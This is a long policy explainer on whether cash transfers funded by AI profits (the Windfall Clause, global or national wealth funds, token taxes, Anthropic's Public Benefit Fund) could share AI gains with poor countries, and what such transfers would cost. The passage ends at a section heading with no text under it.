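# Can International Cash Transfers Share AI Gains with Countries That Own No AI?

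## What a cross-border AI dividend would be and why it is proposed

A cross-border AI dividend is a proposed regular cash payment, funded from the profits, taxes or shares of AI companies, to individuals who live outside the country where the money originates. No government, company or charity runs one at scale. The proposal responds to the worry that most profits from AI go to companies and shareholders in a few countries, while much of humanity lives in countries that own almost none of the industry. The question is whether cash could bring part of the gains to those countries, and whether it would do enough good there to justify the effort.

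One version is a global fund that would hold and invest AI-derived wealth on behalf of humanity, much as a sovereign wealth fund invests for a single nation. Yelizarova sketches it in *The Missing Institution*, an essay for the Windfall Trust, a group that studies how to share AI wealth. The money could come from company pledges, equity stakes or taxes. The fund would make recurring payments to individuals, starting with the poorest communities and expanding to others as it grew. The essay leaves open how the payments would be delivered. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households, commonly uses mobile money, a balance tied to a phone number that the recipient can exchange for cash at a local shop. Under such a scheme, a farmer in Malawi might get a text message every month announcing a payment funded by corporate profits in California.

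Yelizarova presents the payment as an entitlement. In this view, everyone has a claim on the proceeds of AI because AI systems rest on public data, shared infrastructure and knowledge built up over many generations. The proposal also assumes a future in which AI does a growing share of valuable work and income shifts from workers to the owners of capital, though the essay does not present this as a forecast.

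AI-rich countries could share cash, the inputs to AI (such as computing power and training), or access to finished systems. Clare, Manning and Dennis draw this distinction in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a summary of research at the think tank GovAI. Cash leaves recipients the most freedom, but it does little for a government that wants a say in how the technology develops.

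### What owning no AI means

A country "owns no AI" if it has no leading AI company, few of the chips and data centres that AI runs on, and few residents with shares in the companies that own them. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* lists 17 leading publicly traded AI-related companies as of the end of 2025. Eleven are based in the United States, two in China, two in South Korea, one in Taiwan and one in the Netherlands. The prominent privately held AI companies are also mostly American or Chinese.

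The spending behind the data centres is just as lopsided. According to the World Bank, five American companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) were on course for about $775 billion of capital expenditure in 2026. Argentina's GDP was $681 billion in 2025, and Pakistan's was $408 billion. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), a paper on taxing AI use, describes the advanced chips as concentrated in a handful of developed countries, which have legal authority over them and priority in using them, while other countries have to rent access.

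The location of a company's headquarters is a poor guide to who owns its shares. Norway has no leading AI company, but its sovereign wealth fund holds shares in most of the large American technology firms, so Norwegians gain when those firms do. Most low-income countries have no comparable fund, and few of their residents have savings to invest.

The line between owners and non-owners isn't sharp either. India's Sarvam AI trains its own models, and a Malaysian company launched a locally designed AI chip in 2025. According to the World Bank, developing countries supply about half of world exports of the products that go into AI systems, led by China, Mexico, Malaysia, Viet Nam and Thailand, none of which is a low-income country.

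### How gains could arrive without a dividend

People can benefit from AI that they do not own. If AI makes goods cheaper to produce, import prices may fall. *AI meets trade*, an OECD study (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026), estimates that AI will add between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in real income per person, depending on the country. In the study's model, countries slow to adopt AI still gain from cheaper imports, but they need strong adoption at home to stay competitive in the industries that AI affects most.

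Katya Klinova, who works on AI for development at the UN's Global Pulse innovation lab, is more doubtful about the benefits of cheap goods. Sellers may keep the savings where competition is weak. Even where prices fall, imports do not supply roads, power or housing. She gives the example of smartphones, which are now common in villages where houses have dirt floors and no sanitation.

Local use of AI looks more promising, at least in some places. The World Bank describes a mathematics tutor in Ghana that works by text message on basic phones. Two half-hour sessions a week over eight months produced nearly a full year of learning, at about $5 per pupil. In the Indian state of Telangana, AI weather forecasts led some smallholders to spend up to a third more on their farms and saved others as much as $560. But a business assistant on WhatsApp in Kenya helped only owners whose businesses were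 already performing well. Economic structure also limits these gains. Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues point out in *AI and the global productivity divide* that most productivity gains from AI arise in knowledge-intensive services, of which poor countries have few.

Countries could also gain through exports, though AI competes with some of the workers who produce them. Call centres and back-office work have created many jobs in India and the Philippines. According to the World Bank, the amount of work going to developing countries on one large online freelance marketplace fell 39 percent in 2025. The wider evidence is mixed, since some studies suggest that AI could increase outsourcing by making these workers more productive.

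That leaves migration, in which workers move to the places where AI raises incomes and send money home, but rich countries restrict it. *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) cites Lant Pritchett's argument that these restrictions do further harm by keeping unskilled wages high in rich countries, which gives companies there too strong a reason to automate the jobs that migrants would have taken. Once developed, the machines are cheap to use everywhere, including in the countries the migrants would have left.

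### Why a whole country could lose

Korinek and Stiglitz argue that a new technology can make an entire country poorer in absolute terms, not just leave it behind other countries, while the world as a whole gets richer.

Their model has rich countries that own capital K, a term that covers machines and the skills of trained people, and a poor country that owns only ordinary labour. The poor country sells its labour to the world in the form of simple goods such as textiles. World output Y depends on K and on the world's total labour L:

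Y = K^α × L^(1−α)

The exponent α is the share of world income that goes to the owners of capital. Workers receive the rest, so the wage is (1 − α) × Y/L. For the poor country, this wage is also the price of its exports relative to its imports.

Automation raises α, capital's share of output, because capital takes over tasks that labour used to do. Output rises, which pushes the wage up, but labour's share of it falls, which pushes the wage down. The net effect is a lower wage as long as K/L, the ratio of capital to labour, is below e^(1/(1−α)).

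Suppose K/L is 2 and α rises from 0.4 to 0.5. Output per worker then rises from 1.32 to 1.41, or about 7 percent, while the wage falls from 0.79 to 0.71, or about 11 percent. A country that sells only labour loses that 11 percent. Korinek and Stiglitz get the same result for exporters of natural resources when a technology lets producers use less of those resources. Their example is an oil exporter that relies on its oil revenue to buy food.

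The loss may be temporary. Higher returns encourage investment, capital accumulates, and in the simplest version of the model wages eventually rise above their original level. But if land or minerals are scarce enough, their owners can capture the gains and leave workers permanently worse off. This theoretical model dates from 2021, before ChatGPT, and shows that a national loss is possible but not how likely it is.

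When the winners and losers from AI live in one country, its government can tax the winners to compensate the losers. Korinek and Stiglitz observe that no system of global government exists to do this across borders, and that political will would be scarce even if one did, since governments look after their own citizens. A cross-border dividend would be an attempt to provide that compensation, but it is not the remedy they propose. They want rules that let poor countries tax the digital companies operating within their borders, joint enforcement of competition law, and looser patent rules for developing countries. They also suggest that public spending on things like schools and clinics may be easier to direct by need than cash transfers, and less open to corruption.

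### What the data show so far

The World Bank estimates that generative AI could automate about 4.5 percent of existing jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2 percent in high-income ones. The shares of jobs that AI could make more productive are closer, at 16.2 and 18.7 percent, according to the press release for the bank's report, *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026).

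Less disruption also means that developing countries have less to gain from AI, and they are adopting it more slowly. The World Bank estimates that, on current trends, AI will raise productivity more than twice as much in advanced economies as in developing ones, and it attributes about two-thirds of the difference to wider adoption. In the most optimistic scenario it reports for the 2020s, AI raises potential growth from 1.2 to 3.6 percent a year in advanced economies and from 4.1 to 4.9 percent in developing countries. Developing countries would still grow faster, but their lead would shrink from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3, so they would catch up more slowly. This is a milder outcome than the absolute loss in Korinek and Stiglitz's model.

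National averages can also hide who benefits within a country. In *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, an IMF working paper, Fan and Nguyen (2026) used records of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude to value the working time that AI saves at about $2.7 trillion a year across 86 countries. They then built an index of how far the gains tilt towards well-paid occupations. A score of zero means no tilt, and a score near one means almost all the gains go to the best-paid occupations. The United States scores 0.49, while Tanzania, where professionals make up fewer than 5 percent of workers, scores 0.98. The tilt fell in 53 of 110 countries between November 2025 and February 2026. Software engineers have been overrepresented among Claude's users, so the scores may overstate the concentration. Even so, they suggest that AI could raise a poor country's income for some time without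 reaching most of its poor, whereas a payment to individuals would reach them directly.

Researchers at the Center for Global Development (CGD), a think tank in Washington, have similar concerns. In 2024, CGD's *Three Reasons Why AI May Widen Global Inequality* argued that rich countries have better networks and more capital for using AI, that poor countries lack the safety nets to absorb job losses, and that automation threatens the export industries through which poor countries have usually grown. More recently, the economist Daniel Björkegren, writing for CGD, reported conflicting data on AI use. The gap between rich and poor countries seemed to be shrinking in ChatGPT data for 2024–25 but was widening in newer data from Microsoft. He thinks early users in poor countries are mostly wealthy.

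### The case that cheap AI closes the gap

One serious objection to a transfer is that markets may spread AI's benefits anyway, which Clare and colleagues acknowledge could make sharing schemes redundant. Prices for advanced models are falling rapidly. People in more than 150 countries have downloaded open-weight models hundreds of millions of times, and anyone can run and modify these models. CGD's *SMS Charges May Be Inhibiting the Use of AI* notes that almost anyone in the world with a smartphone can ask a chatbot several questions a day for free.

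AI is also reaching poorer countries faster than earlier technologies did. According to the World Bank, poorer countries adopted the steam engine about 80 years after rich ones, electricity 40 years after, and computers and the internet 20 years after. Middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch.

If this continues, users may gain more than owners. Competition pushes the price of an AI service towards the cost of running it, and the user keeps any value above that price. A year of mathematics is worth far more than $5 to a Ghanaian pupil. AI companies would then also earn small profits, so a dividend that depended on those profits would pay out little.

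But access is still very uneven. The World Bank reports that by April 2025, nearly 25 percent of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 0.7 percent in low-income countries. According to CGD, roughly a billion people have a total of about 1.7 billion mobile phones without active internet service. The share of notable new models that developers release openly has also been falling since 2020.

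Cheap AI also does nothing to protect wages. If companies in Chicago can use a free model to handle customer calls, a call centre in Manila loses them as clients. The gains from replacing that work go to consumers and business owners across the rich economies, so a levy on AI companies alone would miss most of those gains. The case for paying a country therefore depends largely on whether it mainly uses AI or mainly sells work that competes with AI. The Philippines sells a lot of work that a chatbot could replace, so it has a stronger case for compensation. Rural Malawi sells very little such work, so the case for a dividend there rests mostly on poverty.

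### Terms and tests

No cross-border AI dividend exists, so the evidence has to come from the most similar existing transfers. An *unconditional cash transfer* is money given to a person or household with no rules about how to spend it or what to do in return. *Official aid* (official development assistance, or ODA) consists of grants and cheap loans from governments to poorer countries, as the OECD counts them. A *remittance* is money that a migrant sends to family or friends in their home country.

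Comparisons between countries often use *purchasing power parity* (PPP), a conversion that makes a dollar buy the same amount of goods everywhere. The World Bank's *extreme poverty line* is $3.00 a day at PPP in 2021 prices; until 2025 it was $2.15 in 2017 prices. About 847 million people live below the line, according to CGD's *We Can Spend $50 Billion a Year Effectively*.

A dividend would have to meet four conditions. Someone must be able to raise the money. The cash must improve recipients' lives. The inflow must not harm their economies and governments so much that it cancels the benefit. And the payers must keep paying every year, which is far from certain after donor governments cut official aid in 2025.

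## Proposals for collecting AI profits and sending them abroad

A cross-border dividend would need funding from companies that would rather keep the money or governments that would rather spend it at home. The existing proposals rely on contracts, shares, taxes and gifts, but few would require anyone to send money abroad. They differ in whom they bind, what triggers a payment and how easily a payer could avoid it.

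### A promise made before the profits arrive

The Windfall Clause is a contract in which an AI company promises to give away part of its profits if they exceed a substantial fraction of the world's total output. Yelizarova gives 1 percent as an example. The clause binds only the companies that sign it. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) at Oxford University's Centre for the Governance of AI set out the idea in *The Windfall Clause*.

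The best time to sign is early, while nobody knows which company will win, because a promise that takes effect only after a huge success then costs each company little. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that US corporate law allows directors to make such a promise. Signing would be expensive for a company that already earned enormous profits, and its shareholders would have good reason to object.

In a talk on the proposal, O'Keefe (2019) used the name "Windfall Function" for the schedule that sets how much a company owes based on its earnings. In this made-up example, world output is $120 trillion a year. A company owes nothing on its first $120 billion of annual profit (0.1 percent of world output), 5 percent on profit between $120 billion and $1.2 trillion, and 25 percent on anything above that. The last column divides the payment among the 847 million people in extreme poverty, without subtracting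 delivery costs.

| Annual profit | Amount owed | Per person in extreme poverty |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0 | $0 |
| $600 billion | $24 billion | $28 |
| $2 trillion | $254 billion | $300 |

The payment depends heavily on how the profit is spread across companies. Twenty companies that each earn $100 billion make $2 trillion in total and owe nothing. A company with $2 trillion in profit could split in half, with a separate contract for each half, and cut the total payment from $254 billion to $88 billion. A carefully written clause would treat related companies as one, but the gains from AI could still go to many unrelated companies, or to one that never signed a contract.

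Yelizarova's main objection is that companies can shift, hide or reinvest their profits, and so put off reaching the threshold indefinitely. Reinvestment is the hardest to prevent because it is ordinary business and breaks no rules. It may also make the company more valuable. If the company with $2 trillion in profit spends another $800 billion on research and rented computing power, its profit drops to $1.2 trillion and its payment drops by $200 billion, so each extra dollar it spends costs it only 75 cents.

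The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation, objects in *Predistribution over Redistribution* that the clause takes effect only after AI has concentrated wealth to an extreme degree. A company that rich might also have the political influence to get out of its promise.

According to CIP, O'Keefe and colleagues leave open where the clause's money would go, but suggest aiming for the most expected good per dollar. That standard might well favour poor countries, where a dollar buys more, but it could equally favour medical research in a rich country.

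### Shares instead of profits

Yelizarova's global fund would avoid part of the reinvestment problem by owning shares. A profit-sharing contract pays less when a company reinvests its profits in research, but a shareholder still owns part of whatever the research produces. Shares also need no profit threshold. The fund could pay people from dividends or by selling some of its shares.

A fund that owns shares can still lose out if the company issues new shares, which shrinks the fund's stake, or moves its best business into a new company in which the fund owns nothing. Shareholders have some legal protection against this, but the fund would need lawyers and probably votes to use it. It would also have to choose the right companies before they became too expensive. Yelizarova warns that the value may be spread among AI developers, cloud companies, chipmakers and ordinary businesses that quietly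 automate their work.

The fund would also have to be huge. If it paid out 4 percent of its assets each year, it would need about $2.1 trillion to give $100 a year to everyone in extreme poverty.

The fund has no power to make anyone supply those assets. Besides donated shares and taxes, Yelizarova considers a levy on companies that use AI. An AI developer would require any large customer that automated away much of its workforce to pay into the fund, and would cut off customers that refused. She acknowledges that this would work only if the developers cooperated. A developer that skipped the requirement would attract customers from those that imposed it.

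If each person owned a claim on future AI income, very poor families would feel pressure to sell it. Russians faced the same pressure after the Soviet Union collapsed, when the state gave them vouchers for shares in its companies. Most people knew little about markets and needed cash, so they sold the vouchers cheaply to brokers, and ownership ended up with a few oligarchs. Yelizarova contrasts this with Czechoslovakia, which ran large public information campaigns alongside a similar programme and did better, though its economy was also more stable. Banning the sale of claims on AI income would keep families from losing them this way, but it would leave those families dependent on whoever ran the fund.

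This proposal has the clearest commitment of any here to paying people across borders. It also has the least legal backing, since no existing law gives people a stake in a foreign company simply for being human.

### Taxes in the companies' home countries

A government can tax a company without its consent. The United States could tax the profits of its AI companies, or the capital gains of their shareholders, and send part of the revenue to an international fund. The tax would be due every year, without any special threshold, but Congress would have to vote to send any of the money abroad.

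*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2026) models how productive AI would have to become before a government could use the income from automation to pay for a transfer worth 11 percent of GDP, roughly the size of a universal basic income. If the US government captures about 15 percent of that income, AI must be 5.6 times as productive at automated tasks as earlier automation was. If it captures a third, AI must be 3.2 times as productive. Further increases in the government's share, up to full nationalisation, lower this threshold by less and less.

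The requirement falls quickly for smaller transfers. For a transfer equal to a share b of GDP, at the current rate of capture, the model gives:

required productivity = 5.6 × (b / 0.11)^0.66

Nayebi calculates about 3.3 for a transfer of 5 percent of GDP. For 1 percent, which in the United States is roughly $300 billion a year, the same formula gives about 1.15, barely above the level before AI. The model includes income from ordinary machines and software in the automated part of the economy, and it assumes that the government spends everything it captures on the transfer, so the result doesn't show that AI has already produced a spare $300 billion. It does suggest that a rich country could afford a modest foreign dividend long before it could afford a basic income at home, though getting its legislature to agree is a harder problem than finding the money.

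Companies could reduce the tax by moving profits. Irwin and colleagues describe the usual method, in which a company transfers ownership of its software and other intangible assets to an affiliate in a low-tax country and books the profits there. AI companies own many such assets. A government can avoid some of this loss by holding shares, and Nayebi points to Singapore and Abu Dhabi as places where public investments bring in income that taxes would miss. Companies may also move their headquarters to escape high taxes, though they cannot easily move their data centres and power supplies.

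### Taxes where people use AI

Token taxes would let countries without AI companies raise their own money. A token is a small piece of text, often part of a word, and AI companies commonly charge by the number of tokens a model processes. Irwin and colleagues propose adding a percentage tax to that charge, which would go to the government of the country where the customer is. With a 10 percent tax, a company that bills a user in Argentina $1 would owe Argentina 10 cents, even if the model ran in Virginia.

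The tax would bind any AI provider with revenue above a set level. To check what providers report, Irwin and colleagues want the cloud companies that run the models to act as tax inspectors, in up to three steps:

1. The cloud company compares the provider's token counts with its own records, without looking inside the model.
2. If that fails, the provider pays a standard amount based on average use of that type of model.
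3. As a last resort, the provider has to show auditors how the model generates its text.

Irwin and colleagues say the first two steps are still unsolved technical problems. The same text can be split into tokens in several valid ways, so a provider can choose the count that suits it. Many models also generate hidden reasoning that outsiders cannot count. A business can avoid the tax altogether by running a free model on its own computers, since nobody bills it for using the model. To find such users, Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips, which would need the cooperation of the countries that have most of the chips.

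A poor country could raise little, because few of its people pay for AI. If 100,000 people in a country of 20 million each spent $10 a month on AI, a 10 percent tax would raise $1.2 million a year, or 6 cents per inhabitant. Revenue would grow as AI use grew, but the tax might slow the growth in use. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that companies may pass the tax on to customers and price out those who can only just afford the service.

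The tax also misses some of the countries that AI harms most. If a company in Chicago replaces its call centre in Manila with a chatbot, the tokens are used in Chicago, so the Philippines collects nothing. The United States might not collect anything either, because Irwin and colleagues would exempt AI that businesses buy as an input and tax only final consumers. They do this to avoid discouraging investment, but it fits badly with their aim of replacing the taxes that displaced workers used to pay.

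Countries that try to collect AI profits also risk retaliation. When European countries introduced taxes on digital services, the United States threatened tariffs against those that refused to withdraw them. Irwin and colleagues think that a coalition of countries could resist such pressure, and they cite the European Union's success in passing its privacy and AI laws. A group of low-income countries would have much less leverage, since an AI company could stop selling to them at little cost.

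Where the tax did work, the money would go to a government, and individuals would receive it as a dividend only if that government chose to hand it out. One advantage over foreign giving is that the country would not have to ask anyone abroad for the money each year.

### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Companies can also give voluntarily. In October 2026 Anthropic announced a Public Benefit Fund, described in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). The company would commit 5 percent of its shares, subject to stockholder approval. The board could add another 2 percent each time the company's value rose by 50 percent above a set baseline. Anthropic named large donations to nonprofits and "direct distributions to specific populations" among the possible uses.

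That phrase allows a cross-border dividend but does not promise one. Anthropic discussed only one problem in any detail, the effect of AI on workers, and did not say which countries' workers it meant. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026) reported that the fund's recipients and governance were undecided.

Eight days after the announcement, Anthropic filed the documents for its stock market listing. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), an article from a website built with Anthropic's own model, compares the filing with the announcement. In the filing, Anthropic stated that it had already contributed the shares, about 847 million of them, and did not mention a stockholder vote. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports an offering price of $83, at which the shares were worth about $70 billion.

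The filing also sets a stricter rule for the additions. The share price must close above the milestone on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days, and its average over the last ten days must also be above the milestone. With a starting price of $83, the milestones are about $125, $187 and $280. The board may add nothing, but if it used its full allowance each time, the fund would own roughly 11 percent of the company after the third milestone.

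The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns. Until Anthropic's board approves a separate governance structure, the board decides who gets money and may sell the fund's shares or give them away. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of financially disinterested trustees, generally elects the majority of the directors. This gives the fund some protection from shareholders who would prefer to keep the money, but a family in Malawi has no claim on the fund that it could enforce in court.

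To send people cash, the fund would need to receive dividends or sell shares. Dividends may be a long way off because Anthropic has large contractual commitments, mostly for computing, which Zinner puts at roughly $900 billion. Early payments would therefore probably depend on share sales, and a fall in the share price would reduce those payments.

Anthropic and its staff have pledged more than the fund. The co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their holdings, and about half of the employees take part in a program through which the company matches their share donations. Including the fund, Anthropic counts about 20 percent of its shares as dedicated to the public good. As announced, none of these pledges reserves anything for people in poor countries.

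### National funds that pay only citizens

OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund, and a 2026 bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would transfer shares in AI companies to public ownership. Both plans would pay only citizens. They resemble the plan in a 2021 essay by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. As Yelizarova summarises it, large corporations would have to give shares to a public fund, which could then pay every US citizen each year.

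A law of this kind would be far stronger than Anthropic's fund because it would bind companies that would never contribute voluntarily, and citizens could vote out a government that stopped the payments. Anthropic's fund can pay anyone in the world, but it is not obliged to pay any particular person.

Restricting payments to citizens deprives the world's poor of a large benefit. A fund with $100 billion to hand out in a year could give 340 million Americans about $294 each, which is less than a week's pay for most of them. The same money could give everyone in extreme poverty about $118 each. A person living exactly on the extreme poverty line has about $1,095 a year, adjusted for prices, so $118 would raise that by more than a tenth, and by even more after accounting for lower local prices.

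A national fund could set aside a fixed share for people abroad. But each dollar sent abroad would then visibly reduce citizens' own payments, which is harder to ask of voters than funding an aid budget that few of them ever look at.

### Cheaper AI instead of cash

All these plans collect money and then hand it out. The economists Korinek and Schnidman argue that lowering the price of AI, or charging different customers different prices, can be better than collecting the profits and redistributing them.

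An example shows why they could be right. Suppose an AI service costs $1 a month per customer to provide. An engineer in Texas would pay up to $20 for it, and a shopkeeper in Nairobi up to $5. If the company must set a single price, it earns more by charging $20 and selling only to the engineer (a profit of $19) than by charging $5 and selling to both (a profit of $8). So the shopkeeper goes without a service that is worth $4 more to him than it costs to provide. Taxing the company's profit doesn't change this. But if the company charges $20 in Texas and $3 in Kenya, the shopkeeper gains $2, the company earns another $2 and the engineer loses nothing.

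A 50 percent tax on the original profit would raise $9.50, which would help the shopkeeper more than the discount would. But the tax only transfers money, while the discount creates a new gain. The discount also needs no treaty or vote, since the company profits from it.

The argument gets weaker further down the income scale. A farmer in Malawi might be willing to pay at most 50 cents for the service, which costs a dollar to provide, because she needs the rest of her money for food. She won't buy it at any price that covers the cost. If someone else pays the dollar to give her access, she gets something she values at 50 cents, so she would be better off with the dollar in cash. Free access is worth nothing to her if she lacks a phone or electricity.

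The amount people would pay for a service, however, depends on their income and on what they know about it, so it can badly understate how much the service would help them. A family in Ghana may not have $5 for the mathematics tutor, and may have no way of knowing how much it would teach their child. A free tutor could then do more good than the same amount in cash. This exception applies to particular services that somebody has tested, not to chatbots in general.

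Lower AI prices also leave less money for a dividend. Nayebi finds that opening a concentrated AI market to competition can shrink the income a government can capture. If competition cuts prices for everyone, most of the savings go to the heaviest users, who mostly live in rich countries. Charging less only in poorer countries avoids this by keeping prices and profits high in countries that can afford to pay more. This works only if the company can stop customers in Texas from buying at the Kenyan price.

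So the argument is a good one for students, shopkeepers and office workers in middle-income countries, but it does little to weaken the case for giving cash to people in extreme poverty, most of whom are not yet customers.

### Who has a right to a share

Who should receive the payments depends on whether they are charity or something owed. If everyone owns part of the gains from AI, a retired teacher in Ohio has the same claim as a farmer in Malawi, but if the reason to pay is poverty, the farmer should get far more. Yelizarova's proposal combines the two views, giving everyone a claim but paying the poorest first.

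Yelizarova makes the broadest claim, that AI rests on shared knowledge. The same is true of every business, including a bakery, and few people think that humanity owns part of a bakery. A supporter could answer that the baker's income comes mostly from her own work, while a trillion-dollar profit comes much more from inherited knowledge and from being first. That is a reasonable case for taxing very large profits in any industry, but it doesn't establish how large the tax should be.

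A more specific argument for sharing the profits is that companies trained their models on text and images made by millions of people, often without asking them. Yelizarova suggests giving AI companies the copyright exemptions they want in exchange for an income for the public. The companies can reply that a model learns from a text without taking it away from anyone, and that each person's contribution is tiny. A more awkward problem for a dividend aimed at the poorest is that people who have never been online contributed almost nothing, so payments in proportion to data would go mainly to those who have written the most on the internet.

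Some people in poor countries have a stronger claim because they label images and grade answers for AI companies, often for low pay. The companies can reply that they paid the agreed wage. That reply is weaker if the workers had no better choice, but even then the remedy would be higher pay for those workers, which would not extend to their neighbours.

Another argument for transfers is that if AI lowers wages across a whole country, as it can in Korinek and Stiglitz's model, the people who gained could owe compensation to those who lost. But economic change always harms some people, and we don't normally ask the makers of a better machine to compensate the makers of the old one. The usual justification is that the losers will share in later gains through new jobs or public services. That is much less convincing when the losers live in a country that can neither tax the winners nor send its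 workers to the countries where the winners live.

If shared knowledge and data justify a public stake in AI, a national fund that pays only Americans keeps a share that belongs to others, because much of that knowledge and data came from abroad. A defender can point out that American taxpayers paid for universities, courts and power lines that the companies depend on. That would justify a larger share for Americans, but hardly the whole fund.

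Someone who thinks extreme poverty is reason enough to give doesn't need any of these claims. An accepted right would make the payments more permanent, because people find it harder to stop paying a debt than to stop making a gift.

### Signing, paying and enforcing

Each design works on paper if people do what it requires. The theory has little to tell us about whether they would.

If only one company signs a Windfall Clause, its rivals gain an advantage, because investors will prefer a company that has promised nothing. This hardly matters while the promised payment looks remote, but it matters more as the profits get closer. Anthropic's fund shows that a company will set aside a large block of shares, at least when its founders want it to and its own board keeps control, but not that a company would accept an obligation somebody else could enforce.

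The terms of such gifts leave companies a lot of room to change their minds. Experts interviewed for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, Associated Press, 2026) said that Anthropic's structure gives it wide freedom to decide how to measure its benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come when public benefit becomes costly. Ortutay notes that Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, where it had no legal force.

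Even a binding contract needs someone to enforce it. Future recipients of a windfall don't know who they are, so a charity or a trustee would have to sue on their behalf, probably in an American court. The US government could then tax or block the payment, or Congress could decide that so much money should stay in the country. In the example above, the company owes $254 billion a year, and politicians seem unlikely to leave a sum that large alone.

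Yelizarova answers that a crisis can make seemingly impossible changes possible. In 1944, after a depression and near the end of a world war, 44 countries met at Bretton Woods and created the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. This is an encouraging example of how quickly institutions can be created. But these institutions mainly lend to governments, which are expected to repay, and the countries that paid in received votes and influence. A dividend would require rich countries to give money every year to individuals who can offer them very little in return.

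## Estimates of what it would cost and how fast money could be delivered

The annual cost of the dividend depends on its aim. Economists have estimated in detail the cost of bringing nearly everyone up to the extreme poverty line. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) estimates that cutting the global rate of extreme poverty to 1 percent would cost $304 billion a year, which is 0.28 percent of world GDP, or 0.47 percent of the GDP of the OECD countries.

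The estimate uses the older poverty line of $2.15 a day and household surveys from 34 countries, home to 76 percent of the world's extremely poor people. In those countries, cutting the poverty rate from 13 percent to 1 percent would cost $211 billion a year in ordinary 2023 dollars. The global figure extends this result to countries without suitable surveys.

One of the five authors, Paul Niehaus, co-founded GiveDirectly and is still a director, according to the 80,000 Hours podcast, so he has an interest in cash transfers looking affordable. The team wrote down its procedures in advance and logged later changes, which limits how much it could tune the results.

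### Paying people whose incomes nobody knows

The *poverty gap* is the total sum that would lift every poor person exactly to the poverty line if somebody knew each person's income. With that knowledge, a programme could reach the 1 percent target in the 34 countries for $52 billion a year. But national surveys typically cover between 0.001 and 0.01 percent of the population, so governments have no direct measure of almost any household's living standard. If they asked people their incomes to decide whom to pay, people would have a reason to understate them.

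Governments instead rely on *targeting*, which means deciding whom to pay, and how much, from observable signs of poverty. The usual method is a proxy means test. Officials survey a small sample of households in detail to find the traits, such as roof material, that best predict living standards. They then record those traits for every household and pay a fixed sum to households with low predicted consumption.

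Sahoo and colleagues use the same kind of information but also let the amount vary. Their rule amounts to:

payment = c − q, or nothing if q is above c

Here c is the poverty line and q is a low estimate of the household's consumption, set so that only a small fixed share of households with the same traits consume less. If that share is 2 percent, and 2 percent of large farming families with thatched roofs and no phone live on less than $0.90 per person a day, every such family gets $1.25 per person a day. If 2 percent of families with a refrigerator live on less than $2.40, no family with a refrigerator gets anything. Every group that receives money ends up with the same small share of people still in poverty, and a larger budget makes that share smaller.

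The team trained neural networks on 60 percent of each survey and tested the resulting payments on the other 40 percent. The networks used between 40 and 420 traits, depending on the country. The team left out income because officials can't easily check it. It also left out ethnicity, religion and caste because using them would be politically contentious.

The rule above gives more to people who are likely to be poorer. A programme that aimed only to reduce the number of poor people would instead start with those just below the poverty line, since they are the cheapest to lift over it. In the 34 countries, the rule above reduced the number of poor people at least as cheaply as a rule designed for that purpose. The rule designed for that purpose also needs more information than the surveys can reliably supply.

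### Why the cost is four times the poverty gap

A made-up village of 100 people, with the same ratios as the study and a poverty line of $2 a day, shows where the extra money goes. Thirty-eight people live under thatched roofs. Seven of them live on $1 a day, five live on $1.50, and the other 26 are not poor. Of the 62 people under metal roofs, one is poor and lives on $1.50 a day.

An official who knew everyone's income could lift the 12 poor people under thatch to the $2 poverty line for $9.50 a day. If she can see only their roofs, she has to pay $1 a day to all 38 people under thatch to be sure of lifting those who live on $1. That costs $38 a day, four times as much, and most of the extra money goes to the 26 people who were not poor. It is still only 19 percent of the $200 a day needed to give all 100 people a universal income of $2, because she pays nothing to the 62 people under metal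 roofs and only half the poverty line to everyone else.

One person is still poor. To reach him, the official would have to pay 50 cents to everyone who lives under a metal roof, which would add $31 a day to the cost. This is why the study estimates the cost of reducing the poverty rate to 1 percent rather than to zero.

The table gives the yearly cost of different payment rules in the 34 countries at the $2.15 line. The first two amounts come from the study, and the others follow from its ratios.

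| Payment rule | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Exact amounts, with every income known | $52 billion |
| Amounts that vary with household traits | $211 billion |
| One fixed amount for eligible households | $293 billion |
| Amounts that vary only by region and between town and country | $306 billion |
| The same amount for everyone in a country, set country by country | $370 billion |
| The full $2.15 a day for everyone | $1.1 trillion |

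All the options in the table except the last would leave about 1 percent of people in poverty. If everyone is entitled to an equal dividend, it belongs in one of the last two rows and costs at least 75 percent more than the targeted version for the same effect on poverty. The difference is much smaller in the poorest countries. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the survey found 84 percent of people in extreme poverty, most of a universal payment would go to people below the poverty line, while in Mexico, where the rate is 1 percent, nearly all of it would go to people above the line.

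Targeting also has to be accurate enough to justify its cost. In Togo, Sahoo and colleagues compared household questionnaires with satellite images, which are cheaper to collect. Payments based on satellite images alone cost 18 percent more than payments based on questionnaires. Using the questionnaire would add $16 million in survey costs but save $272 million in transfers.

The size of each payment also matters. Many existing programmes pay about a fifth of what a poor household already consumes. Payments that small lift only a few households over the poverty line, so the poverty rate would not fall very far however large the total budget. A dividend of $100 a year, or 27 cents a day, would have the same problem, although it would still help a family living on a dollar a day.

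### Why the published totals differ

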